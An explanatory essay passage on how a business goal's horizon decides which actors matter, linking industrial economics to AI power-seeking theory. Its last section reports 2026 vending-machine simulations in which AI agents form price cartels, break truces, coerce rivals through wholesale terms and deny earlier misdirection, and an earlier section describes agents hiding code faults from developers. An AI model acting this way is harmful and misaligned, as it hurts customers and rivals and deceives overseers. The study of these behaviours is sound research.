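Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, accepted that almost any event in the world might affect what a manager ought to do, but argued that the manager rarely needs to know about the event itself. Suppose tin becomes scarcer because a mine closes or someone finds a profitable new use for it. Its price rises and its users buy less. The few people who know about a new use send tin there, others fill the gap this leaves, and the effects spread to substitutes for tin and then to substitutes for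 those. Tens of thousands of people use less tin, and hardly any of them know why. Hayek compared producers watching prices to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

For example, a can maker buys 10 tonnes of tin a year at £30,000 a tonne and makes a profit of £100,000. When a large mine closes, the price rises to £36,000 a tonne, which would add £60,000 to the firm's annual costs. The firm finds a way to use one tonne less, which saves £36,000 of tin but slows production at a cost of £15,000. This is the right response, and the firm can make it without knowing that the mine closed.

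The firm's profit has still fallen by £39,000. It would have made the full £100,000 if the mine's owner had kept the mine open, so the owner belongs to the footprint even if the can maker has never heard of the mine. Hayek argues that a buyer needs to know very little, but the buyer's profit can depend on much more than the buyer needs to know.

Over a longer horizon, the cause of the shortage can matter too. Suppose the can maker could lease a machine for five years at £66,000 a year, and the machine would save two tonnes of tin a year. The firm gains £6,000 a year if tin stays at £36,000 a tonne and loses £6,000 a year if the price soon falls back to £30,000. Today's price is the same whether the mine has closed for good or will reopen in the spring, so the firm can't tell from it which outcome to expect. A futures price would help, but it is only the market's best guess at the later price.

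Prices make it easier to ignore small actors. If thousands of workshops each use a little tin, none of them can move the price enough to noticeably affect a can maker's profit, so the can maker can treat them all as a single number. It can't treat the owner of a mine that produces a tenth of the world's tin this way, because that owner could move the price noticeably. Hayek acknowledged that prices do this job less well when they are rigid, although other terms of a contract may then change instead. A carmaker that can't get a specialised part after a flood may lose sales whatever price it offers.

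### Rivals who are easy to replace

Free entry can make individual rivals less important over a long horizon. In the earlier Cournot example, five firms each just covered a fixed cost of 100 a month, including a normal return. Suppose that return is 50, so each owner sees a profit of 50 a month. If one firm closes, the other four each earn an extra 44 a month until a new firm opens. If that takes three months, the closure adds 132 to each remaining firm's profit, which is 22% of a year's profit but only 4.4% of five years' profit. With a threshold of 5%, any one rival is in the footprint of the one-year goal but not of the five-year goal.

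This works only if a new firm replaces the one that closed. Without a replacement, each remaining firm would gain 2,640 over five years, or 88% of its expected profit, so the firms' profits still depend on potential entrants as a group.

Averages can have a similar effect when a market has many firms. *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms* (Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, 2008) studies a type of model in which each firm has a level, such as the quality of its product, and can invest to raise it, though the investment may fail. A firm leaves if it can sell its assets for more than it expects to earn by staying. To plan perfectly, a firm has to consider how many rivals are at each level. With just 20 firms and 40 levels, storing the best decision for every possible situation would take more than 20 million gigabytes of memory.

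Weintraub and colleagues replaced this with a much simpler rule. Each firm knows its own level and the long-run average number of rivals at each level, and it ignores what its rivals are doing now. In an oblivious equilibrium, every firm makes the best plan it can on this basis, and new firms enter at a steady average rate at which

δ × V = K

Here V is the expected value of a newly opened firm, K is the cost of setting it up and δ is the discount factor, which appears because a new firm earns nothing until the next period. This free-entry condition applies only to what a firm expects before it enters, so a firm whose investments later succeed can earn well above the normal return.

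A firm can sometimes ignore its rivals because their good and bad luck tends to cancel out. Suppose each rival sells either 80 or 120 units a month, with equal chances and independently of the rest. Their total sales typically vary by about 6% around the average with ten rivals, and by about 0.6% with 1,000. But if one more firm sells either 80,000 or 120,000 units, as much on average as the other 1,000 put together, the total varies by about 10%, so a firm in that market should track this large rival.

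The study's main theorem has a similar condition. As a market grows, a firm gains less and less from tracking its rivals if very large firms are rare enough. For any small amount, there must be a size above which firms' expected effect on others' profits stays below that amount, however large the market becomes. Weintraub and colleagues gave Microsoft's position in software as an example where the approximation would probably fail, even though the industry has many other firms.

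For the footprint, this result is stronger than Hayek's. The proof shows that as the market grows, a firm's actual profit becomes close to what it would earn if its rivals always stayed at their long-run average. Individual rivals' fluctuations therefore hardly change the firm's profit in a large market, whereas the mine's closure changed the can maker's profit a great deal.

The number of firms the approximation needs varies widely. Weintraub and colleagues report one example in which it worked well although the four largest firms had almost the whole market, and another in which it failed until there were more than 1,000 firms. In *Oblivious Equilibrium for Concentrated Industries*, Benkard, Jeziorski and Weintraub let every firm track a few dominant rivals and average the rest. In their computer experiments, this method often came close to the full solution where the simpler approximation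 didn't. A firm in a concentrated industry might therefore need to watch only a few rivals individually.

Averaging also relies on chance events affecting each firm independently. The theorem leaves out events that affect a whole industry at once, but Weintraub and colleagues dealt with those in another paper. If 100 shops follow the same software, their decisions don't cancel out. An oblivious equilibrium also can't describe firms that keep prices high because each expects the others to punish a price cut, since those firms have to watch each other.

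### How discounting limits the horizon

A business that discounts future profit at 10% a year counts £100 of profit in seven years as about £51 today (£100 ÷ 1.1⁷). If it expects to earn the same profit every year forever, the first five years make up 38% of the total value and the first 20 make up 85%. A goal like this therefore has a limited horizon in practice, even with no official end date.

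Suppose an actor permanently reduces the firm's annual profit by a fraction k, starting T years from now. The total then falls by the fraction

k × δ^T

The actor belongs to the footprint only if this is larger than the threshold. With a threshold of 1%, the effect has to start within the following times:

| Permanent loss of annual profit | Discount rate of 5% | Discount rate of 10% | Discount rate of 20% |
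|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 years | 7 years | 4 years |
| 10% | 47 years | 24 years | 13 years |
| 100% | 94 years | 48 years | 25 years |

At a discount rate of 10%, a new competitor that takes a tenth of the firm's profit matters if it arrives in year 20 but not in year 30. Nothing that happens after about year 48 matters, even if it destroys the business.

These limits are long compared with most of the responses measured so far. The gain from higher Uber fares had almost gone after eight weeks, a new bulk carrier took about two and a half years to arrive, and most of the growth in the response to tariffs came within seven years. Discounting at 10% would give some of these effects less weight but exclude few. It mainly stops the footprint from growing over later decades, and has little effect on the difference between a goal judged over one day and one judged over five years.

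Profit growth weakens the effect of discounting. If profit grows by 5% a year, it takes about 15 years, rather than about seven, for a year's profit to count half as much as this year's. Many business targets involve no discounting. An owner who asks for a 25% market share at the end of year five gives no weight to the first four years, so a competitor that opens in year four matters as much as one that opened in year one if both have the same sales by then.

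### Brands and firms that stay in front

In some markets, little seems to change for decades. In *Brand History, Geography, and the Persistence of Brand Shares*, Bronnenberg, Dhar and Dubé (2009) studied 34 packaged-goods industries in the 50 largest American cities. Brands had larger shares in the cities closest to where they started than in those farthest away. For six industries, they knew the order in which the leading brands had entered each city. Earlier entrants had an advantage, typically large enough to determine how the brands ranked.

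Shoppers' lasting brand preferences help to explain this. In *The evolution of brand preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow used data on where people had lived to separate the effect of past experience from that of current prices, advertising and product availability. Two neighbours who use the same supermarket may buy different coffee because they grew up in different cities. Lasting preferences explained 40% of the geographic variation in market shares, and the researchers' simulations suggested that these preferences make it much harder for new brands to enter. In an early version of the study, also called *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, experiences from 50 years earlier still affected what people bought. How long preferences lasted depended on how much firms advertised and how visible the product was to other people.

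In a later survey, *The Formation of Consumer Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg and Dubé (2016) still counted persistent market shares among the striking regularities of consumer goods markets.

A leader can also stay in front for a long time by chance. Suppose one firm has 35% of a market and its nearest rival has 25%. Neither has a lasting advantage, and each firm's share randomly moves up or down by about two percentage points a year. The rival has about an 11% chance of overtaking the leader within five years and about a 46% chance within 23 years, so more than half of such leaders would keep first place for the whole 23 years.

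Sutton (2007), in *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate*, used a random process like this as a benchmark for 45 Japanese manufacturing industries over 23 years, starting in the mid-1970s. The benchmark predicted that about 25 of the original leaders would lose first place at some point. Only 18 did, slightly below the range that chance would normally produce. No new entrant took the lead, and the leaders of the seven most concentrated industries all kept first place.

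Sutton found the extra persistence only in industries where the lead hadn't changed in the first five years. Those industries had fewer later changes of leader than the random benchmark predicted, while later changes in the other industries fitted the benchmark. Mergers between leading firms were rare in Japan, which made the data easier to interpret but may make them a poor guide to countries where mergers often reshape an industry.

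*The persistence of market leadership* (Kato and Honjo, 2009), another study of Japanese manufacturing, covers 1975 to 2004. It found that leaders kept their position for 20 years on average. Leadership tended to last in capital-intensive industries and those with legal cartels, where newcomers would probably find it harder to compete.

These studies measure market shares, so they can't establish how long high profits last. Dennis Mueller examined lasting differences in profit rates in his 1986 book *Profits in the Long Run*. In an earlier version of his paper, Sutton (2004) wrote that Mueller was unusually frank that his conclusion about how persistent these differences were rested on a subjective judgement. Economists had no agreed benchmark, so they could disagree about whether 20 years was a long time.

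A firm with a stable market share may still depend on what its rivals do. Sutton describes Japanese margarine makers that kept introducing new varieties; one firm's 1990 brochure listed scores of them. Market shares hardly moved because rivals quickly copied every success. If they had stopped copying, shares might have changed a lot, so the rivals were important actors even while shares were stable.

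The Japanese beer industry had a similar period in the late 1970s, when brewers competed by introducing oddly shaped containers and new sizes of bottle and can. Market shares stayed stable. In the 1980s the fourth-largest brewer, Asahi, launched Asahi Dry. Its rivals were slow to respond, and Asahi rose to second place. The market leader, Kirin, eventually launched its own dry beer, which sold less than Asahi's over the next decade. Sutton suggested that the brewers reacted differently because they had different beliefs about which ideas would work, and that an outside economist could hardly have measured those beliefs in advance. A forecast based on the stable shares of the 1970s would not have predicted the change.

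### Profit and market share compared

What the owner measures partly determines whether a longer horizon brings in more actors. Suppose demand in the Cournot example grows until a − c doubles from 60 to 120, with costs unchanged.

| | Firms | Units each firm sells | Monthly profit above the normal return | Each firm's market share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demand | 5 | 10 | 0 | 20% |
| Higher demand, entry blocked | 5 | 20 | 300 | 20% |
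| Higher demand, free entry | 11 | 10 | 0 | 9.1% |

With free entry, each original firm ends up selling as much as before and earning the same profit, but its market share falls by more than half as the number of firms grows from five to eleven. An owner who cares about long-run profit has little reason to mind the six new firms, but one who cares about market share is much worse off. The difference is largest over a long horizon because each firm still has 20% of the market before anyone enters.

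If entry is blocked, high profit lasts only as long as the barrier does. Suppose a council issues only five licences. If it lifts the limit, each firm eventually loses 300 a month. Because new firms need time to open, the council may be irrelevant to a one-month goal, but it may matter more than any single competitor to a five-year goal. In other markets, a court that can overturn a patent or a landlord who owns the only suitable site might play the same role.

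Each rival also matters more when a barrier keeps new firms out. If one of the five licensed firms closes and no other firm may replace it, the remaining four each gain 176 a month, and each firm's share rises from 20% to 25%. In the market with free entry, if one of the eleven firms closes, the others each gain 19 a month and each firm's share rises from 9.1% to 10%, but only until another firm opens.

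A barrier can make a market-share goal more predictable, as the history of packaged goods suggests. A coffee brand with loyal customers may expect to keep about the same share for ten years, even though its share depends on rivals' sales from the first day. This stability doesn't extend to profit. The margarine makers kept their shares by continually developing new products, and the share figures don't include the cost of doing so. Keeping first place is also easier than keeping a particular share, since a leader whose share falls from 50% to 35% may still be first.

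A longer horizon therefore gives slower responses time to affect the result and makes particular actors important if they are large, hard to replace or able to decide who else can enter, but it doesn't steadily increase the number of individual actors who matter. This narrower claim is weakest for long-run profit in markets with many small, independent firms that newcomers can easily replace. It is also weak where existing suppliers quickly compete away any gain, as Uber drivers did by working longer hours, and for market share in old packaged-goods markets where customers rarely change brands. In online retail, rivals with fast pricing software may already affect the result by the end of the first day, which leaves less for a longer horizon to add.

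## When dependence gives an agent a reason to influence others

A firm's profit can depend on something the firm has no reason to try to influence. An ice-cream seller earns more on sunny days but can't change the weather. The seller also earns more when the café next door charges high prices, and may be able to help keep those prices high, for example by not starting a price war.

### Tracing a decision through to the score

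Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse cases like these with causal influence diagrams. Each diagram contains a decision, a score and other events, with arrows from causes to effects. An instrumental control incentive is a reason to influence something as a means of raising one's score. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive only if its arrows lead from the decision to the thing in question and from there to the score.

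In the earlier example, a firm cuts its price from $5 to $4.50, and its rivals match the cut after 30 days. In a causal diagram, one arrow leads from the firm's price to today's sales, and another leads from today's sales to its profit. A third leads from its price to the rivals' response. If the owner scores the firm on day 1, no arrow leads from the response to the score, because the rivals haven't responded yet. If the owner scores total profit on day 60, the response changes sales from day 31 onwards, so a path leads from the firm's price through the rivals' response to the score.

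The formal definition isolates the part of a decision's effect that passes through one event. Let U be the score, X the event and d a possible decision. Write U(X_d) for the score if the agent sticks to its best decision but X turns out as it would have under d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every best way of deciding,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where E means the expected value. With a 60-day horizon, the firm does best by staying at $5, which earns it $120,000. Now suppose it stays at $5 but its rivals cut their prices on day 30 anyway, as they would have if it had cut first. If its sales then fall to 700 units a day, it earns only $102,000. The $18,000 difference is what the firm's decision is worth through its effect on the rivals alone. With a one-day horizon, the firm does best by cutting its price and earns $2,100 whatever the rivals do a month later.

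An agent can therefore influence others just by not provoking them. The firm with the 60-day goal has a reason to control its rivals' prices, and it acts on that reason by keeping its own price unchanged.

The weather fails the other part of the test because no arrow leads to it from the ice-cream seller's decision, although one leads from the weather to the seller's takings. The seller would benefit from choosing the weather, which Everitt and colleagues call positive value of control, but has no instrumental control incentive. Their example is a program that recommends posts and earns a score for clicks. It would benefit from choosing the opinions that users arrive with, but it can influence only the opinions they have after reading. It could do so by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users' clicks are easier to predict.

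A decision can also affect people without giving the decision-maker a reason to influence them. The grocer's early lorries woke the neighbours, but the shop has a reason to keep them happy only if its goal is judged over a period long enough for them to get early deliveries banned.

When the score is a running total, extending the horizon can add paths but can't remove any, because the longer total includes everything in the shorter one. The footprint can shrink, as it did when the caterer's £60 order was measured against five years of takings. But winning the order still adds £60 to the total, so the shop has as much reason to win it as before.

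The diagrams show whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. When the bakery in the furniture town hired a sixth person, the path from its decision through the town's wage to its profit was complete, but the effect was only 90p a week. Everitt and colleagues point out that the analyst also has to know what causes what. Their theorems cover a single decision and treat everyone else's behaviour as part of the surroundings. Rivals and potential entrants plan too, so economists usually study these cases as games.

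### Leasing machines to keep a competitor out

Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, examined how an established firm can use investment to change what a potential entrant expects to happen after it enters. In the version he published in 1980, the established firm first chooses its capacity, and the potential entrant then decides whether to enter. If it enters, the two firms compete as in Cournot's model. Otherwise, the established firm has the market to itself.

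Suppose the price is £100 minus £1 for every unit that all firms together sell in a month. Making one unit takes £10 of materials and one machine, which costs £30 a month on a lease that the firm can't end early. An entrant also has fixed costs of £200 a month, including its normal return.

| Machines the established firm leases | Entrant's monthly profit above its normal return | Does it enter? | Established firm's monthly profit |
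|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | £25 | Yes | £450 |
| 32 | −£4 | No | £896 |

If no other firm could enter the market, the established firm would lease 30 machines and make £900 a month. Leasing two more machines costs it £4 a month and saves it £446.

The extra machines keep the outsider away because the outsider can predict that the established firm would use them. If the outsider entered, the price would be £54. The established firm would gain £23 from selling its 32nd unit, after allowing for the lower price on its other units. That is more than the £10 of materials, and the firm has to pay for the machine either way. If it could return machines for a full refund, the 32nd unit would cost £40 and the firm would cut back once the outsider arrived. Each firm would then sell 20 units, and the outsider would make £200 a month above its normal return. Dixit showed that idle capacity isn't a believable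 threat if the firm would leave it idle after entry too, which contradicted an earlier theory that firms deter entrants this way.

Whether the two extra machines are worth leasing depends on how many years of profit the manager is scored on. Suppose the outsider needs a year to open. Leasing the machines lowers the first year's profit by £48 but raises total profit over five years by £21,360, so a manager scored only on the first year has no reason to lease them.

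More capacity isn't always the right deterrent. Ramey's *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* considers fixed costs that a firm can avoid by leaving the market. With such costs, an entrant can arrive with so much capacity that it drives the established firm out. To prevent this, the established firm typically has to start with less capacity than it would without those costs.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1984), in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*, named the ways a firm can invest to change what its rivals do. The best choice depends on whether the investment would make the firm compete harder and on how its rivals would respond.

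| | The investment would make the firm compete harder | The investment would make the firm compete less hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals back off when the firm competes harder | Invest more ("top dog") | Invest less ("lean and hungry look") |
| Rivals fight back when the firm competes harder | Invest less ("puppy dog") | Invest more ("fat cat") |

The firm with 32 machines is a top dog. *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy*, a set of teaching notes, gives the example of entering a market on a large scale to keep Sony out. A puppy dog might decide against a machine that would halve its costs, because its rivals would expect it to cut prices and would cut their own. A fat cat might spend money to win loyal customers. It would then lose more from a price cut, because those customers would have paid the old price. Its rivals would therefore have less reason to fear a cut and could keep their own prices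 high.

Real firms are harder to classify. The airlines that added seats before Southwest entered their routes may have been acting as top dogs, but they may also have wanted to win passengers' loyalty first.

### Keeping prices high without an agreement

Firms can also influence each other through the prices they charge month after month. In tacit collusion, firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate if it undercuts them. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues explain when this can work in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (2003), a report for the European Commission.

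Suppose n identical firms sell the same product and together make a profit of π a month at a high price. Each makes π/n. A firm that charges slightly less than the others takes the whole market and makes π for one month. From then on, everyone charges what the product costs to make and earns nothing. Each firm is willing to keep its price high if

(π/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) ≥ π

where δ is the discount factor for one month. The series adds up to 1/(1 − δ), so the condition becomes

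δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and ten need 0.9.

Tacit collusion is harder with more firms because each has less to lose and more to gain by undercutting the others. Suppose the firms in a market make £120,000 a month between them. If there are two, each makes £60,000, and one that undercuts the other gains an extra £60,000 once, then loses £60,000 every month. If there are ten, each makes £12,000, and one that undercuts the rest gains an extra £108,000, as much as it would lose over the next nine months. Ten firms would also find it harder than two to settle on the same price without talking to each other.

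The month in this example is the time rivals take to respond. If they take T periods, the condition becomes δ^T ≥ 1 − 1/n. The next table shows the largest number of firms that could keep the price high if they all discount future profit at 10% a year.

| Rivals respond after | Largest number of firms |
|---|---|
| 1 day | About 3,800 |
| 1 month | 126 |
| 1 year | 11 |
| 5 years | 2 |
| 8 years | None |

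In practice, 3,800 firms are unlikely to keep a price high without an agreement. The model assumes that they all sell the same thing at the same cost, notice every price cut and face no new competitors. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that the theory identifies which outcomes are possible but doesn't predict which one an industry will reach. The comparison between rows is more useful. When rivals respond quickly, a firm that undercuts them has little time to profit before they retaliate.

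According to Ivaldi and colleagues, the American government bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion between suppliers. When orders are large and infrequent, a supplier has more to gain from undercutting the others, and they have to wait longer to retaliate.

Retaliation also depends on rivals noticing the price cut. Suppose two firms can't see each other's prices and each month there is a probability μ that demand disappears. A firm that sells nothing can't tell whether its rival undercut it or there were no customers. If both respond to a month without sales by abandoning the high price for good, they need

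δ ≥ 1/(2 × (1 − μ))

With a 20% chance of no demand, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If that chance exceeds 50%, tacit collusion is impossible in this model however patient the firms are. The likely entry of a new firm also makes collusion harder, because a firm loses less from retaliation if the entrant would soon have ended the high profits anyway.

In theory, a known final date prevents tacit collusion. Suppose two managers know that their owners will stop scoring them after month 12. In month 12 neither has future profit to lose, so both undercut. Since they will undercut in month 12 whatever happens, neither gains by keeping the price high in month 11, and the same argument applies to every earlier month. A five-year goal with a fixed end would then support high prices no better than a one-month goal.

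This conclusion holds only if each manager is confident that the other will follow the same reasoning all the way back. It also fails if nobody knows the final date. If there is a 10% chance each month that the market will end, each manager's discount factor is in effect multiplied by 0.9, which still leaves the discount factors of two patient firms far above 0.5.

### Longer horizons and AI agents that seek power

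Writers on AI risk argue more broadly that an AI agent may have reason to acquire money, computing power and influence over people even if nobody asked it to, because these help with many different goals. A longer horizon gives the agent more time to acquire and use them.

The council that issued only five licences provides a small-business example. If it votes to lift the limit and new firms take a year to open, each existing firm will then lose 300 a month. An agent maximising one firm's profit over a month has no reason to influence the vote. Over five years, lifting the limit would cost the firm 14,400, all of it in the last four years, so the agent has a reason to lobby the council even though its goal doesn't mention the council.

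The argument about AI risk concerns much larger kinds of influence, but the agent still has to gain power early enough to use it before its goal expires. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of an agent that has to fetch coffee within five minutes. If it can't take over the world in that time, a takeover won't help it get the coffee.

The agent also has to understand what power would let it do. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) calls this strategic awareness. A strategically aware agent can predict about as well as a human can what would happen if, for example, it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it uses these predictions when it plans.

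An agent may also have a longer horizon than its developers intended. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that training could give highly capable AI systems goals that conflict with human interests and extend beyond the situations encountered in training. They argue that such systems could seek power to pursue these goals, and they present this as a danger developers need to work to prevent.

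Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put part of the argument on a mathematical footing in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They measure how much power an agent has in a situation s by how well it could do from there on average across many possible goals:

power(s) = ((1 − δ)/δ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest discounted score the agent could expect from s onwards under a given goal, and R(s) is the part it gets immediately. The first factor makes results comparable across discount factors. An agent that can still choose between many futures usually has more power than one that can choose between few, because one of those futures is more likely to suit its goal, whatever that goal is.

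For example, suppose a firm can either start one line of business now and keep it forever, or spend a month raising money and then choose the best of three other lines. Each line would earn a fixed monthly amount, with every amount between £0 and £100 equally likely, and the firm knows all four amounts. Raising money is the better choice in a fraction 0.75 × δ of cases.

| Monthly discount factor | Share of cases in which raising money is better |
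|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.5% |
| 0.50 | 37.5% |
| 0.90 | 67.5% |
| 0.99 | 74% |

A firm that cares mostly about next month usually starts at once. A patient firm usually raises the money, because it has a three-in-four chance of finding the best line among the three.

Some of the theorems hold for every discount factor, but only when one action leaves the agent all the options that another does, without extra delay. In the example the three extra lines arrive a month late, so the result depends on how patient the agent is. A related theorem about long-run options applied only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, which is equivalent to a discount factor of exactly 1. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended it to discount factors close to 1, with some exceptions.

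The theorems describe agents that always find the best plan for their goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also notes that the theorems cover "most" goals only in a limited sense. Roughly, if one lists every way of reassigning the same rewards to different situations, at least as many reassignments favour the choice that leaves more options open as favour the other. But developers don't pick an agent's goal at random from such a list, so the count doesn't give the probability that a particular agent will seek power.

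An agent that has to make as much profit as possible already has a reason to acquire money, because its success is measured in money. The theorems about random goals give agents with other goals a reason to keep their options open.

### Barak and Edelman's objection

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman accept that developers might build capable AI systems with long-term goals, but doubt that these systems would have a decisive advantage over people. People would also have help from AI systems with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program. Barak and Edelman therefore compare a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers to a company run entirely by AI.

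The main argument is that greater intelligence helps less with more distant outcomes. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but for a day many months ahead, neither does much better than the seasonal average. Companies and countries involve many people whose behavior is hard to predict, so an elaborate ten-year strategy may go wrong however clever its author is.

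Uncertainty about long-run effects can remove the incentive to influence them, as well as the ability to act on it. Suppose a decision today will change a firm's profit in ten years by £1 million, with a gain and a loss equally likely. The expected effect is zero. The decision will still affect profit, but a firm that cares only about expected profit has no reason to choose one way or the other.

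As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored about 1.2 above, but the executives earned roughly three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to running a large company, companies would choose executives from much nearer the top of the range.

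Critics replied that these tests measure only some of the abilities executives need and that experience also matters. High pay could even be a sign that an executive's ability makes a large difference to a company.

Another reply challenged the comparison with the weather. Temperatures stay within a limited range, whereas money and technology can accumulate for decades. An agent can expect more money to help without knowing which products will sell in ten years. Uncertainty can even strengthen the reason to acquire general-purpose resources. A furniture maker who knows what customers will want can buy the right machines now, but one who doesn't has more reason to keep cash.

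In the discussion that followed, Barak answered that fairly simple methods can predict long-run trends of this kind, and that people can use these methods too. This is a good answer to the claim that an AI system would forecast much better than people, but people and AI systems could still have the same reason to accumulate resources.

Barak and Edelman also suggested that developers might be able to extract useful short-term components from an AI system with long-term goals. Edelman, posting on the forum LessWrong as benedelman, later agreed that this would probably be extremely hard.

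They argued that training on short tasks doesn't by itself produce long-term goals. For example, an AI that writes code might write a faulty test, fail its current task, then use the test to get easy rewards on later tasks. If its training rewards each task separately, it has no reason to accept the first failure. One critic described how a longer horizon might develop anyway. Suppose developers reward AI systems for how well their programs seem to work an hour after launch, and some systems learn to hide faults. Developers find the faults a month later and train the systems to avoid such cases. The systems might learn to stop hiding faults, or to hide them for more than a month.

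Part of the essay is now out of date. When Barak and Edelman wrote it, reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, had worked mainly in games and other simple settings. They expected the useful signal from training to shrink rapidly as tasks got longer. Developers have since used reinforcement learning widely to train AI agents for coding and research tasks with many steps. But most of these tasks are still short-term in their sense, because someone can check the result when the agent finishes. Their claim about strategy is harder to test, because an agent given a five-year business goal on the day the essay appeared would still not have reached its scoring date.

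### Why an agent might not act on the incentive

An agent may have a reason to influence someone and a stronger reason not to. In the licence example, influencing the council's vote was worth 14,400 to each of the five firms. If a successful campaign costs 20,000, no single firm will pay for it, although the five together would gain 72,000. They could share the cost, but each has a reason to let the others pay. An agent that managed all five firms and had to maximise their combined profit wouldn't have this problem, so it would have a reason to run the campaign even if no separate manager did.

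Legal penalties can make illegal influence less attractive over a longer horizon. Suppose a price-fixing agreement raises a firm's profit by £100,000 a year, with a 40% chance that the authorities fine the firm £2 million in year three. A manager judged on the first year's profit gets credit for the extra £100,000. Over five years, the firm gains at most £500,000 and the expected fine is £800,000, so the agreement loses money on average. If the authorities were unlikely to discover it, or the fine were much smaller, a manager judged over five years would have more to gain from price-fixing than one judged on the first year. Tacit collusion carries less legal risk, since competition law usually bans explicit agreements.

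The agent may also care about more than the owner's score. A manager who thinks bribery is wrong will refuse to bribe a councillor even if nobody would ever find out. An AI agent might likewise refuse because its training has made it honest, or because it gives more weight to an instruction not to contact officials than to profit. A causal influence diagram needs to include these values as separate parts of the score. A diagram that includes only profit will show an incentive to bribe the councillor, but it isn't enough to predict whether the agent will do it.

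Agents can also overlook an incentive. Online sellers left their prices unchanged partly because managers weren't paying attention, and shipowners who ordered new vessels partly overlooked their competitors' orders. An AI agent that tracked rivals' orders more carefully than these shipowners did might notice more opportunities to influence those rivals. It could then behave quite differently from a human manager with the same goal, horizon and legal limits.

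## What AI agents have done when told to make a profit

In 2026 several research groups put AI agents in charge of simulated businesses and recorded how they treated competitors and suppliers. The agents ran on language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some earlier research, such as *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, studied only pricing. In that paper, language models set prices in a simulated market with few sellers, and prices settled above the competitive level although the models had not been told to collude. In the newer tests, agents also buy stock, negotiate with suppliers and sometimes write to their rivals, so they have more ways to influence the firms their profit depends on.

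### A year with a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, an agent manages a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. It starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. It searches for suppliers online, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or go out of business, and deliveries can arrive late. The agent is told it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance at the end of one year", so stock left over on the last day adds nothing to the score, and neither does a good reputation with customers.

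In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results for three models that first ran a machine alone and then competed against each other.

| Model | Average final balance alone (six runs) | Average final balance in Arena (four games) | Difference |
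|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

All three earned less with two competitors next to them, so at a 1% threshold the rivals as a group are clearly in this one-year goal's footprint. The percentages are rough because each average covers only a few runs. They also reflect both the customers an agent lost to its rivals and anything it gained by trading with them.

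### A price floor that lasted a day

In July 2026, Andon Labs ran six Arena games between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which ones. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol was the first to propose fixing prices. Drinks cost the agents $1.50 a bottle, and it suggested that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 also charged $2.14. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

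Whether a price cut like this pays depends on how the rivals respond. Suppose each of three machines sells 30 bottles a day at $2.15 and makes $19.50. An agent that takes all 90 sales at $2.14 makes $57.60, a gain of $38.10 for one day. If the others then only match its price, each machine makes $19.20 a day, and the lower profit takes 127 days to cancel the agent's gain. If they start a price war and the price falls to $1.80, each makes $9 a day, and the gain is canceled within four days. A rival that wants to protect the agreement therefore needs to make a price war look likely.

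Opus 5 threatened price wars. It had begun selling goods wholesale to its competitors, and it offered them discounts only if they kept their retail prices at levels that suited it. This is a clear example of an agent acting on an instrumental control incentive. Its instructions asked only for a high bank balance, but its wholesale terms affected its rivals' retail prices, which affected how many customers came to its own machine.

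Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six games. It also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and ways to divide up the products.

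Other Claude models had tried similar methods. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and months later denied having done so. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so it could dictate the competitor's prices. It was the only model to start price collusion in its Arena games against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other, internal business simulations.

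### High scores without collusion

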